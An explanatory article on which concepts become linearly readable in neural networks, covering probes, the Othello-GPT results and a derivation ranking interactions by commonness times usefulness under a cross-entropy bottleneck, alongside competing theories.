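# Testing theories of which concepts become linearly readable in neural networks

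## What linear readability is and what a theory of it must predict

Linear readability is the degree to which a weighted sum of a neural network's internal activity can recover some property of its input. When a language model reads "The keys to the cabinet", for example, it computes many thousands of numbers. A researcher can test whether adding up some of those numbers, each multiplied by a fixed weight, reveals that the subject is plural. Such sums are right almost every time for some properties but hardly better than guessing for others, sometimes even in networks that handle the property well. This matters in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, because many methods for monitoring and steering language models assume that the properties of interest are linearly readable. Several theories try to predict which properties will be.

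### Representations, directions and probes

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. It holds a list of numbers, called activations, at each token's position, and each layer adds its own contribution to these numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes this running total as the channel through which the parts of a transformer exchange information. The list at one layer and position is the representation of the input there. It can have a few hundred entries in a small network and several thousand in a large one.

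A representation is a list of numbers, and so a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a vector of length one in that space. Projecting a representation onto a direction means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, which gives a single number. For example, projecting the representation (3, 4) onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, and projecting it onto (0.8, −0.6) gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0.

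Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that stays recognisable from one context to another. Testing requires a narrower definition, in which a concept is a property with a defined value for every input in the test set. For example, "the subject is plural" qualifies if every test sentence has a subject, but "the text is polite" qualifies only once someone has decided how to score politeness.

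Researchers measure linear readability with a probe, a classifier trained to predict a property from a model's representations while the model itself stays frozen. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) critically reviews this standard method. A linear probe for a yes-or-no concept computes w · h + b, where h is the representation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and it answers yes when the result is positive. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −2, the representation (3, 4) scores 3 and gets a yes, while (1, 0) scores −1.4 and gets a no. A concept's linear readability is how well the best such probe does on unseen inputs, for a stated model, layer and dataset.

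### What language models train on

Language models are usually trained to predict the next token, not to make concepts readable. Given "He is the", the model must assign a probability to every token that could follow. It has a vector for each token, and the dot product of that vector with the last layer's representation is the token's score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose there are only three tokens, and "king" scores 2, "queen" 1 and "cabbage" 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

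Cross-entropy is the penalty for a prediction, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.41 if that token was "king" and 2.41 if it was "cabbage". Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average penalty.

There is already some linearity in this set-up. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write out the comparison of two tokens. The total in the softmax cancels, and what remains is

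log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u_queen − u_king),

where h is the last-layer representation and each u is a token's vector. In the example this is 1 − 2 = −1. So a weighted sum of the last representation fixes exactly how much the model prefers one token to another, and a concept that amounts to such a choice is linear there by construction. The algebra covers only the last layer, whereas experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle ones. It is also silent on concepts that no pair of tokens expresses.

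### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that networks store concepts as directions goes back at least to word vectors, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". Even then, how well the pattern held depended on the test. Lee and colleagues note that one popular set of word vectors scored 75% on analogy questions but under 30% on a larger benchmark of the same kind. The name "linear representation hypothesis" caught on much later. Lee and colleagues count two new papers using it in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

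Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, pointed out that people were using the phrase for two different claims. In the strong form, all the features that a network uses are linear directions, while in the weak form only some are. ("Feature" is the usual word in this literature for a concept as the network represents it.) Barez and colleagues write the strong form as h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a direction and each α measures how strongly its concept is present in the input.

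The strong form is probably false. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples, including the days of the week, which two language models represent as a circle, and numbers, which other models represent as a spiral. Smith also argued against the assumption that every direction means something a person can interpret, and later remarked that "is wrong" would have been better wording for the title. The counterexamples are less damaging to linear readability than they seem, because a straight line can separate any one day on the circle from the other six. A linear probe given the circle's two dimensions can therefore still pick out Monday.

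By contrast, one good example confirms the weak form, and no number of failures can refute it, because a defender can always reply that the failed concept was not among the "some". The successes also don't generalize, since finding a direction for sentiment doesn't show whether there is one for tense, and a result about one model may not hold for the next.

Lee and colleagues repair the hypothesis by making each claim specific. The researcher fixes the model, the layer, the concept, the dataset, a measure of error and a tolerance ε. The concept is then linearly represented if there are weights W and constants b for which

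average error of (W h(x) + b) as a prediction of y(x) ≤ ε,

where x runs over the dataset and y(x) is the concept's true value. If the measure counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the left side is simply the probe's error rate. "At layer 4, a linear formula gets the number of the subject wrong in at most 5% of these sentences" is a claim that can fail. The choice of 5% is arbitrary, and somebody who picks 30% may reach the opposite verdict from the same data, so the tolerance has to be set before the probe runs.

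### Information can be present without being readable

"The network represents the concept" can mean that some formula, however complicated, would recover the concept from the representation. Linear readability is stricter because it requires the formula to be a weighted sum.

Whether a linear probe can read a concept depends on the form in which the representation holds the information. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) notes that no representation holds more information about a concept than the input does, but a network that has merely copied its input holds all of it. Suppose A and B are input features, each either 0 or 1, and the concept is "exactly one of them occurs". If the representation is just the pair (A, B), the four possible inputs are the corners of a square, with the two yes cases at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the two no cases. If the network also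 computes the product AB, which is 1 only when both features occur, the weighted sum A + B − 2AB equals 1 when the concept is true and 0 otherwise. A linear probe now succeeds, although the representation has gained no information.

The product AB is the simplest interaction, a nonlinear combination of input features that a network must compute before a weighted sum can read it out. A network can hold only a limited number of interactions, so a large part of a theory of readability is explaining which ones the network computes and keeps.

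### Othello and the choice of concept

The best-known illustration uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move flips every enemy disc that it encloses in a line, so a square can change colour many times after somebody has played there. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer trained only to continue lists of legal moves, without ever seeing a board. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, could recover from its representations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, which suggested that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

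Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same network and changed the labels. They asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Their accuracies were these:

| Labels | Probe | First layer probed | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 62.2% | 75.0% |
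| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The low scores are worse than they look, because always guessing the most common state for that square at that point in the game gets 61.8% without using the network. In 2026, Garg reran the comparison against a stronger baseline, a predictor that uses who last played on each square and how long ago but doesn't compute flips. This baseline reached 80%. The linear probe for black and white reached only 74.5%, so its score is no evidence that the network computes flips. The linear probe for mine and theirs reached 98.6%.

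Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one set of labels into the other, so the difference cannot lie in the information. The translation has the same structure as the example with A and B. A disc is black when either it is mine or it is white's turn, but not both. The network evidently computes whose disc is whose, but does not combine the answer with the turn in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

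This is a real discovery, but it also shows how hard the linear representation hypothesis can be to falsify. Nanda and colleagues present the result as a sign that the hypothesis has predictive power. That is partly fair, since the hypothesis predicted a linear encoding somewhere, and there was one. But it did not predict the labels "mine" and "yours", which came only after "black" and "white" had failed. If the new labels had failed too, that would not have counted against the weak hypothesis.

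### Readable does not mean used

A probe shows what an outsider can extract from a representation, but finding out whether the network itself uses that information requires an intervention. Nanda and colleagues took 1,000 partial games and added the "mine" direction for a chosen square to Othello-GPT's representation at each layer, as if the disc there had changed owner. They then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors per position was 2.72 without the edit and 0.10 with it, which shows that Othello-GPT uses these directions.

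A concept can be linearly readable in a network that doesn't use it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer Othello network in which the board is linearly readable but plays no part in the choice of move, though it does in a four-layer network. Language models show a similar gap. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe found the right answer on 73.9% of the trials where the model had given a wrong one.

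Even when a probe tracks something the model uses, it can rely mostly on components that have little effect on the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the representations of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into thousands of learned components. They ranked the components by their weight in a truthfulness probe and, separately, by their effect on the model's true-or-false answer. The top components in the two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing the shared components flipped the model's answer on up to 27% of statements, while removing the same number of components that ranked highly only in the probe flipped 6%.

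Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, swapping some middle-layer representations changes the predicted count, although probes recover little of the count there. A theory that correctly predicts readability may therefore still be wrong about use, so the two need separate tests.

### What a predictive theory has to supply

The repaired hypothesis makes each claim testable, one concept in one model at a time, but it does not explain why one concept passes and another fails, which Lee and colleagues list as an open problem. Predicting only that a concept will be readable would be a weak test of a theory, because such a prediction is too easily correct. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point out in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a wide enough network with random weights makes any sufficiently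 smooth property linearly readable.

A theory makes a stronger prediction if it ranks a list of concepts, or of directions, from most to least readable before anyone has fitted a probe. The ranking can use the training data, the training loss and the size of the network, but not the probe scores. The definitions of the concepts also have to stay fixed, because otherwise relabelling could rescue a failed prediction, as in Othello. If the probes then show that a concept near the bottom of the list is more readable than one near the top, the theory is wrong about that pair. Five concepts can be ordered in 120 ways, so a full match is unlikely to be luck. But a simpler rule, such as ranking by frequency alone, might match just as well, so it has to be tested too.

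*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (2026) proposes a ranking of this kind, in which interactions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction come first, and tests it in three settings. On synthetic data, researchers write the rule that generates the inputs, so they can calculate how common and how useful each interaction is. In small transformers trained from scratch, they still control the data, but the network has to learn how to compute the interactions. In large pretrained language models, they control neither the data nor the training, and they have to estimate the theory's quantities from text.

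## Deriving a prediction from the training loss: common and useful directions

*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* derives its ranking by assuming that the network has a fixed dictionary of interactions, meaning a list that doesn't change during training, and must pass them through a bottleneck, a layer with fewer dimensions than there are interactions worth keeping. If the interactions are uncorrelated, they survive in order of commonness multiplied by usefulness. If they are correlated, the theory predicts a subspace, a set of directions taken together, rather than a list of named interactions.

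The derivation below is a reconstruction from standard results, and the study's own proof may take another route.

### The ideal scores

For example, a model that has computed the interaction "the text is in Spanish and the last word was *la*" can raise the scores of feminine Spanish nouns. The word *la* alone would not be enough, because French and Italian have it too.

Let φ(x) be the list of values that all the interactions in the dictionary take on an input x, each shifted so that its average over the training data is zero. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) splits cross-entropy into the entropy of the text, which no model can remove, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. A perfect model has zero KL divergence, which requires the difference between any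 two tokens' scores to equal the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies in that context. For example, if *casa* follows a context twice as often as *mesa*, its score should be ln 2, or about 0.69, higher.

The theory supposes that these ideal scores are a weighted sum of the interactions:

ideal scores = z₀ + W φ(x).

Here z₀ is a baseline score for each token, and W is a table with one row per token and one column per interaction. The column for the Spanish interaction is positive for feminine Spanish nouns and near zero for most other tokens.

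### What an error in the scores costs

Suppose the model's scores are off by a list of errors e, one per token. For small errors, the extra loss on that input is approximately

½ eᵀ F e, where F = diag(p) − p pᵀ.

The list p holds the tokens' probabilities, and diag(p) is a matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The expression eᵀ F e is the variance of the errors, with each token weighted by its probability. There is no term proportional to e because the loss is at its minimum at the ideal scores, where its slope is zero.

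In the earlier example, "king" had probability 0.67, "queen" 0.24 and "cabbage" 0.09. An error of 1 in the score of "king" gives a variance of 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.22, so it raises the loss by about 0.11. The same error for "cabbage" gives a variance of 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.08 and raises the loss by about 0.04. An error of 1 in all three scores doesn't change the loss, since softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

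The matrix F is the softmax's Fisher information, a standard measure of how strongly a small change in the scores changes the probabilities. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that it gives the natural distance between representations that feed a softmax, because it reflects how the model uses them. Under ordinary distance, a large change in the score of "cabbage" would count as important even where it had no noticeable effect on the output.

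The approximation has some support in real language models. In *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the representations of trained models and compared the resulting loss with the formula. The quadratic term became strongly predictive for changes of moderate size when they measured the loss against the model's own original prediction. A first-order term dominated when they used the token that actually came next, as expected, because the loss on a single continuation has a nonzero slope. The derivation needs the average over continuations because the slopes cancel only in that average, and only if the model's probabilities are already right.

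### What fits through the bottleneck

The last layer's representation h has only d numbers. Suppose it is a compressed copy of the interactions, h = Q φ(x), where Q is a table with d rows. The model then multiplies h by U, the table of token vectors, to get its scores, so the product UQ replaces W. This product has rank at most d, which means that all its columns are mixtures of the same d lists of token scores.

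The errors are now e = (W − UQ) φ(x). Let S be the covariance matrix of the interactions, with their variances on the diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. If F is the same for every input, averaging the extra loss over the data gives

excess loss ≈ ½ ‖ F^½ (W − UQ) S^½ ‖².

The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, whose square is the sum of the matrix's squared entries. S^½ is the matrix that gives S when multiplied by itself, and F^½ is defined the same way for F. S appears in the formula because it is defined as the average of φφᵀ over the data. Under this formula, an error in W matters more if it lies along directions that are common in the data (S) and if it affects tokens to which the model assigns high probability (F).

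Training must now find the matrix of rank d closest to W under this weighting, a problem solved by the Eckart–Young theorem. The singular value decomposition writes the weighted matrix T = F^½ W S^½ as a sum of pieces, each with one input direction, one output direction and a strength, called its singular value. The best approximation of rank d keeps the d pieces with the largest singular values. The remaining loss is half the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values.

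Word2vec is a close precedent. This older method learns a vector for each word based on the words that occur near it. In *The Spectral Underpinning of word2vec*, Jaffe, Kluger and colleagues (2020) expanded its softmax objective for small vectors and found that the leading singular vectors of a table of word relations should approximately solve it. On one artificial dataset of points scattered around a circle, the solution of the full objective had a correlation of 0.98 with the leading eigenvector.

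Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) went further with a more practical version of word2vec in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. They replaced its loss with a Taylor approximation and proved, under one restriction on how the loss weights word pairs, that the best d-dimensional vectors keep the top d directions of a matrix computed from word counts. They then trained the approximate model on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia and got vectors very similar to word2vec's. This makes the method credible, but it isn't evidence about transformers, because word2vec gives a word the same vector in every context and so has no interactions to compute.

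### The commonness-times-usefulness law

The simplest case is the one in which the interactions are uncorrelated and affect the scores in unrelated ways. Formally, S is diagonal and so is WᵀFW. Each piece of the decomposition then belongs to a single interaction i, and its squared singular value is

σᵢ² = Sᵢᵢ × (wᵢᵀ F wᵢ),

where wᵢ is the interaction's column in W. The factor Sᵢᵢ is the interaction's variance, its commonness. The factor wᵢᵀ F wᵢ is its usefulness, the variance of the changes it makes to the tokens' scores, again counting each token by its probability.

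Commonness here is measured by variance. A yes-or-no interaction that occurs with probability q has variance q(1 − q), which is largest when q is 50%. An interaction present in 99% of inputs therefore counts as just as common as one present in 1%, because in both cases a model that always assumed the usual value would be wrong on only 1% of inputs.

Consider four such interactions and a bottleneck with d = 2:

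| Interaction | Occurs in | Variance | Usefulness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% of inputs | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.0100 |
| B | 10% | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.0450 |
| C | 1% | 0.0099 | 2 | 0.0198 |
| D | 20% | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.0320 |

Ranking by the products selects B and D, ranking by commonness alone selects A and D, and ranking by usefulness alone selects B and C. The excess loss is half the sum of the products left out, which is 0.0149 for B and D, 0.0324 for A and D, and 0.0210 for B and C. Because the three rules predict that a probe will find different pairs of interactions, an experiment with numbers like these can distinguish between them.

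Neither variance nor usefulness is meaningful on its own, because each depends on the units. If a researcher codes B as 0 or 10 instead of 0 or 1, its variance rises by a factor of 100. The entries in its column of W shrink by a factor of 10 to compensate, so its usefulness falls by a factor of 100 and the product of the two stays the same.

The law predicts a cut-off in readability, not a gradual decline. With d = 2, a linear probe should recover B and D perfectly and learn nothing about A or C. As the bottleneck narrows, the network should lose interactions in order of their products, smallest first. At d = 3 it should keep C as well as B and D, and at d = 1 it should keep only B. If d is large enough for every useful interaction, the law doesn't rank them by readability. Probe scores that decline smoothly down the list need a further explanation, such as noise, incomplete training or correlated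 interactions.

### When interactions are correlated

Interactions in real text overlap, which changes the prediction. Suppose two interactions, M and N, each have variance 1 and usefulness 1. Their values have a correlation of 0.8, but their effects on the scores are unrelated, and the bottleneck has room for one number. Variance times usefulness is 1 for both, so the simple law ranks them equally, and someone applying it might expect the network to keep one and drop the other.

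The decomposition gives a different answer. Here the squared singular values are those of the covariance matrix, 1.8 for the sum M + N and 0.2 for the difference M − N. The network should therefore keep only the sum. Readability then follows from the usual formula for R², the share of a concept's variance that a linear formula explains. The covariance of M with the sum is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and the variance of the sum is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. A linear probe for M therefore reaches

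R² = 1.8² / (1 × 3.6) = 0.9,

and a probe for N does equally well. The covariance of the difference with the sum is 1 − 1 = 0, so a probe for M − N scores 0. Keeping M alone would have been worse for the model. M would have an R² of 1 but N only 0.64, and the excess loss would be 0.18 instead of 0.10.

This is a problem for anyone who uses probes to infer what a network represents. A researcher who tests only M gets 0.9 and may well conclude that the network represents M, and one who tests only N may well conclude the same about N. Both probes read the same number, and nothing in the network distinguishes the two interactions.

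### Why the prediction is a subspace

The same example shows why names are the wrong thing to rank. A researcher could have listed the interactions as "M + N" and "M − N" from the start. These two are uncorrelated, with variances of 3.6 and 0.4, and each has a usefulness of 0.5. Multiplying variance by usefulness gives 1.8 and 0.2, so the simple law now gives the right answer, even though the data and the network are the same as before.

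The matrix T removes this dependence on description. Rewriting the dictionary as new mixtures of the old interactions changes both W and S, but the changes cancel in the singular values of T and leave the kept quantities the same as functions of the input. Rewriting the dictionary this way therefore doesn't affect whether a theory predicts these quantities correctly.

The prediction is easier to use after whitening, which means rescaling and rotating the interactions so that they are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. T acts on the whitened interactions, and its top d input directions span the predicted subspace. Any concept that is a weighted sum of interactions is a vector in the whitened space, and its predicted R² is the squared cosine of the angle between that vector and the subspace. A concept inside the subspace gets 1, one at right angles to it gets 0, and M, which is about 18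 degrees from the kept direction, gets 0.9. A researcher can therefore predict scores for concepts that are not in the dictionary, provided they are weighted sums of its entries.

The loss determines only the subspace. If a network's representation is rotated or stretched and the token vectors change to match, the scores stay the same. Karkada and colleagues make the same point about word vectors, which have no preferred set of axes. So the theory can predict how well a probe will read M, but not which individual activations will encode it.

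Sometimes the top directions correspond to concepts we have words for. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, took a small set of sentences that pair organisms with attributes and decomposed a table of which words can follow which contexts. The strongest direction separated plants from animals. The second separated mammals from other animals among the words, but among the attributes it mixed two contrasts. For animals it contrasted traits of mammals with living in water, and for plants it contrasted growth with reproduction. A researcher would be unlikely to include this mixture in a list of concepts to test.

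### A fixed dictionary

All this depends on four assumptions, and each can fail in a way that an experiment could detect.

The derivation assumes that every interaction is already available to the network, which only has to select among them. A real network must learn to compute interactions, and some are much harder than others. "Both of these words occur" is easy, whereas "an odd number of these twenty words occur" is hard, even though each is one entry in a dictionary. If two interactions have the same variance and usefulness but the easier one is reliably more readable, the assumption is wrong.

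Leaving something out of the dictionary can also produce a false prediction. If the researcher had listed M but not N, the theory would have predicted an R² of 1 for M instead of 0.9. In natural text, researchers can never be sure that the dictionary is complete.

Some dictionaries may also be better than others, but the derivation cannot distinguish them because it uses only variances and covariances. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) starts from a dictionary that has far more entries than the representation has dimensions, though only a few entries are needed to describe each input. It proves that any dictionary with even one entry fewer must use twice as many entries to describe some input. If text has such a structure, individual concepts may have a special status that a subspace does not capture. A network would provide evidence for this if it kept M and N apart even though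 their sum would give a lower loss in the quadratic approximation.

### Small scores

The quadratic formula is accurate only when the interactions change the scores slightly. For two equally likely tokens, an error of 0.5 in the difference between their scores raises the loss by 0.0309, close to the formula's 0.0313. With an error of 4, the loss rises by 1.33, but the formula gives 2.

This assumption already holds poorly for C in the table above. C's usefulness of 2 means that it shifts the score difference between two equally likely tokens by 2.8. If the tokens are equally likely whenever C is absent, the exact increase in loss from not knowing C is 0.0047, less than half of the 0.0099 given by the formula. The same calculation for A gives 0.0049, almost exactly the formula's value. A and C therefore change places in the ranking, although B and D still rank highest. In general, the formula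 overrates interactions that are rare and strong. One can test for this by giving a rare, strong interaction and a frequent, weak one the same product. If the frequent one is consistently more readable, the scores are too large for the law to hold.

In language, the problem is more serious than rounding, because many tokens never follow a given context in the training data, and the ideal score for such a token is minus infinity. Thrampoulidis shows that, in a linear model with fixed representations, gradient descent matches the ideal score differences among tokens that do occur, while the weights that exclude the others grow without limit. According to Zhao and Thrampoulidis, if the representation has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, the geometry late in training depends only on which tokens can follow a context, and no longer on how often they do. Usefulness as defined above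 would then lose its meaning. Their result doesn't apply directly to a narrow bottleneck, but it suggests checking whether the order of readability keeps changing during long training on the same data. If it does, the quadratic law can at best describe one stage of training.

Large scores also weaken the limit of d. For example, if at most one of three rare interactions occurs at a time, a network with a two-dimensional representation can put the three cases at the corners of a triangle and everything else in the middle. A straight line can separate each corner from the rest, so a linear classifier can identify all three interactions without error, whereas the quadratic theory allows only two. The R² of each would be only about 0.67, so whether all three count as linearly readable depends on how one scores the probe. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) draws a related distinction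 between features that a network represents as directions and features that are also linearly accessible, and finds that the number a model can store differs between them. If linear classifiers can read many more than d nearly uncorrelated interactions from a d-dimensional bottleneck, the theory is wrong about the capacity.

### A constant F

The derivation uses the same F throughout, but F depends on the model's probabilities, which change with every context. When two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 each, an error of 1 in one score gives a variance of 0.25, about 25 times the 0.0099 it gives when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. The Spanish interaction is useful just after *la*, where many nouns are possible, and nearly useless in the middle of a fixed phrase. If researchers calculate usefulness separately for uncertain and predictable contexts, and readability follows the separate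 values better than the average, then a single F is too crude.

Letting F vary is hard. Karkada and colleagues met the same difficulty with word pairs. If the weights vary arbitrarily from pair to pair, finding the best approximation is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected. They solved the problem only for weights that were constant or had a simple product form.

F measures the effect of a change in the final scores. As *FishBack* (2026) explains, a change in an earlier layer has to pass through the remaining layers first, so the right measure there is JᵀFJ, where the matrix J describes how those remaining layers transform a small change. J also depends on the input. Mudarisov and colleagues estimated this measure in several language models. At almost every layer, changes along the most sensitive directions disturbed the prediction orders of magnitude more than equally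 large changes along the others. The effective number of sensitive directions generally grew with depth but stayed far below the width of the representation. This fits the idea that the loss is sensitive to relatively few directions, but those directions can differ from layer to layer. A ranking computed from final scores may therefore fail in the middle of the network even if it holds at the end.

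Later positions in the text can also use middle-layer representations through attention. An interaction that doesn't help predict the next token may be readable because it helps predict a token ten positions later. If such interactions turn up consistently, the measure of usefulness has to include predictions beyond the next token.

### A minimised loss

Eckart–Young describes the best possible solution, which may differ from the one training finds. For networks without nonlinearities, the two are closely connected. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) analysed such networks under squared error and showed that the singular value decomposition of the correlations between inputs and outputs governs what these networks learn. In the word-vector model of Karkada and colleagues, training from very small initial values learns one direction at a time, strongest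 first, and the time each takes is roughly inversely proportional to its strength. Stopping early would then leave the weaker directions unlearned but preserve the order.

Cross-entropy is harder to analyse. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* studies a two-layer linear network, which it describes as the simplest case of its kind where the solution that cross-entropy training prefers is still unknown, and it gets its results by choosing special starting weights. *How Cross-Entropy Learns Data Modes* studies a two-layer linear network as a penalty on large weights weakens, and also finds directions emerging one after another. But the singular values of these directions grow without limit instead of settling, and even the rescaled scores can overshoot their final pattern. The theory's ranking of directions by importance therefore seems more robust than the exact values it predicts.

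Researchers can check in two ways whether training came close enough to the minimum. The first is to train several networks on the same data, varying only the random starting weights. If the networks keep different interactions despite a clear gap between the d-th product and the next, at least some of them have missed the minimum. The second is available when researchers created the data themselves, because they can then calculate the lowest excess loss possible with d dimensions and compare it with the loss the network reached. In the example with four interactions, the lowest possible excess loss is 0.0149, so a network whose excess loss stays at 0.03 does not meet the condition under which the law applies, regardless of its probe results.

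## Other theories and the concepts on which they disagree

In the derivation above, interactions compete for limited room in a bottleneck, and those that get it become readable. Most other theories involve no such competition. They attribute linear structure to the behaviour of gradient descent, the way the data arose or the architecture. Some predict that every concept of a certain kind becomes linear, however rare it is.

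### Log-odds and gradient descent

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) use a simplified model of text with a list of hidden yes-or-no concepts. A context fixes some of the concepts and leaves the rest open, and the next token settles all of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, and the next token, "king" or "queen", settles it. Every combination of concepts has its own token, so many pairs of tokens differ only in gender. Gender counts as linear if the difference between the two token vectors points the same way in every such pair.

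Their first theorem concerns contexts that leave gender open. Suppose that in all of these "king" is as likely relative to "queen" as "man" is relative to "woman". In terms of the last-layer representation h and the token vectors u, this means that

h · (u_king − u_queen) = h · (u_man − u_woman).

The two differences are then parallel once the directions at right angles to all these representations are projected out. The condition on the odds holds if the concepts are independent of one another, which is a strong assumption for language, where gender is correlated with occupation and many other things.

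The second theorem concerns contexts that do fix the concept. In the simplified model, "king" has zero probability after a context that fixes the gender as female, and a softmax can approach zero only if the difference in scores grows without limit. To isolate this part of training, Jiang and colleagues consider contexts that fix one concept and nothing else, hold the representations of these contexts constant and use an exponential loss. Each pair of tokens then has the same two-way classification problem, and gradient descent converges to the unique direction with the widest margin between the two cases. The cosine similarity between "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" therefore tends to 1, whatever the probabilities of the other concepts. A further theorem shows that when the context representations are also trained, and all the vectors start out orthogonal and equally long, the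 differences between contexts line up with the differences between tokens.

The result here comes from zero probabilities, where the quadratic approximation behind the commonness-times-usefulness law fails. The two theories may therefore describe different parts of the same loss, with the law covering the relative odds of plausible tokens and this theory covering the exclusion of impossible ones.

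### Simulations and checks in LLaMA-2

Jiang and colleagues generated random patterns of dependence among three to seven concepts, sampled combinations of their values and trained a model to predict each full combination from a version with some values hidden. The model consisted of two lookup tables, one with a vector for each context and one with a vector for each combination, or token. The vectors had as many dimensions as there were concepts. For a given concept, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.97 among token differences, among context differences and between the two. The concepts were not independent, so linearity evidently doesn't require the odds to match.

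Gaps in the data, which are common throughout real text, lowered the averages more. With 10 concepts and at most 50 patterns of hidden values, the averages were 0.974 for tokens and 0.946 for contexts. When some combinations of concepts were also missing, the averages fell to 0.951 and 0.777, and with 12 concepts they fell to 0.896 and 0.551. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the larger models had trained too little, or that the missing combinations added zero probabilities that misaligned the vectors.

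The simulations don't test the theory's most distinctive prediction, that frequency doesn't matter. All the conditional probabilities lay between 0.3 and 0.7, so no concept was rare. Jiang and colleagues also tried representations with fewer dimensions than concepts and found that the averages over concepts were only slightly lower. The commonness-times-usefulness law predicts that a few concepts should drop out in this case, but the averages don't show whether any did.

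The checks in a real model are weaker. Jiang and colleagues collected sentences in two languages and averaged the differences between their representations in LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They compared the resulting direction with directions for 27 concepts, computed from pairs of tokens. As predicted, the French–Spanish direction from sentences was more similar to the token directions for translation than to unrelated ones.

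Jiang and colleagues also used Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences in which changing one word reverses the meaning, as when a table doesn't fit through a doorway because it is too "wide" or too "narrow". The average similarity between context differences and token differences was 0.042 when both came from the same pair of sentences and 0.011 when they didn't. Similarity was higher for matching pairs, as the theorem predicts, but 0.042 is far below the theorem's limit of 1. They attributed the low values to the complexity of language and to concepts that need more than one dimension.

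Another of their theorems predicts that unrelated concepts have orthogonal directions, and in LLaMA-2 they nearly do. This is poor evidence for the theory because, as Lee and colleagues note about similar findings, even random concepts are nearly orthogonal in a space with so many dimensions.

All these guarantees of linearity apply only to the last layer. In one 28-layer model that Lee and colleagues cite, probing and steering for traits such as sycophancy worked best at layer 15, and the nonlinear representations in their survey came most often from the last layer. This doesn't strictly contradict the theorems, which assume a much simpler setting than real text, but it suggests that something else produces the linear structure in the middle layers.

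### Concept alignment during training

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study how closely a concept's direction in one context matches its direction in another, and how this changes during training. Their model world has two concepts, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). The shape direction among red objects is the average representation of red squares minus that of red circles, and the shape direction among blue objects is defined in the same way. Concept alignment, α, is the cosine similarity between these two directions. When α = 1, the two directions are the same, which is Jiang and colleagues' condition for linearity.

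Shape can be perfectly linearly readable even when the alignment α is low, because a probe trained on objects of both colours can use the part that the two directions share. Alignment determines how well a probe trained only on red objects works on blue ones. Yang and colleagues show that, if the probe's scores on blue objects are roughly Gaussian, its error rate on them is about Φ(−kα), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and k is half the distance between the averages for blue squares and blue circles, divided by the spread of the scores. With k = 2, the error rate is 2% at α = 1 and 25% at α = 1/3.

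To see what lowers α, let s be +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. The average representation of each of the four classes is then

z₀ + s z_S + c z_C + sc z_SC.

The vector z_S is the signal mode, the part that depends on shape alone. The vector z_SC is the interaction mode. Its coefficient sc is −1 when exactly one of "square" and "red" is true and +1 otherwise, so this mode encodes the XOR of the two concepts. The shape direction is 2(z_S + z_SC) among red objects and 2(z_S − z_SC) among blue ones. If the two modes are at right angles, the cosine similarity is

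α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = ‖z_SC‖² / ‖z_S‖².

A representation without the interaction has α = 1, one with equally strong modes has α = 0, and one with only the interaction has α = −1.

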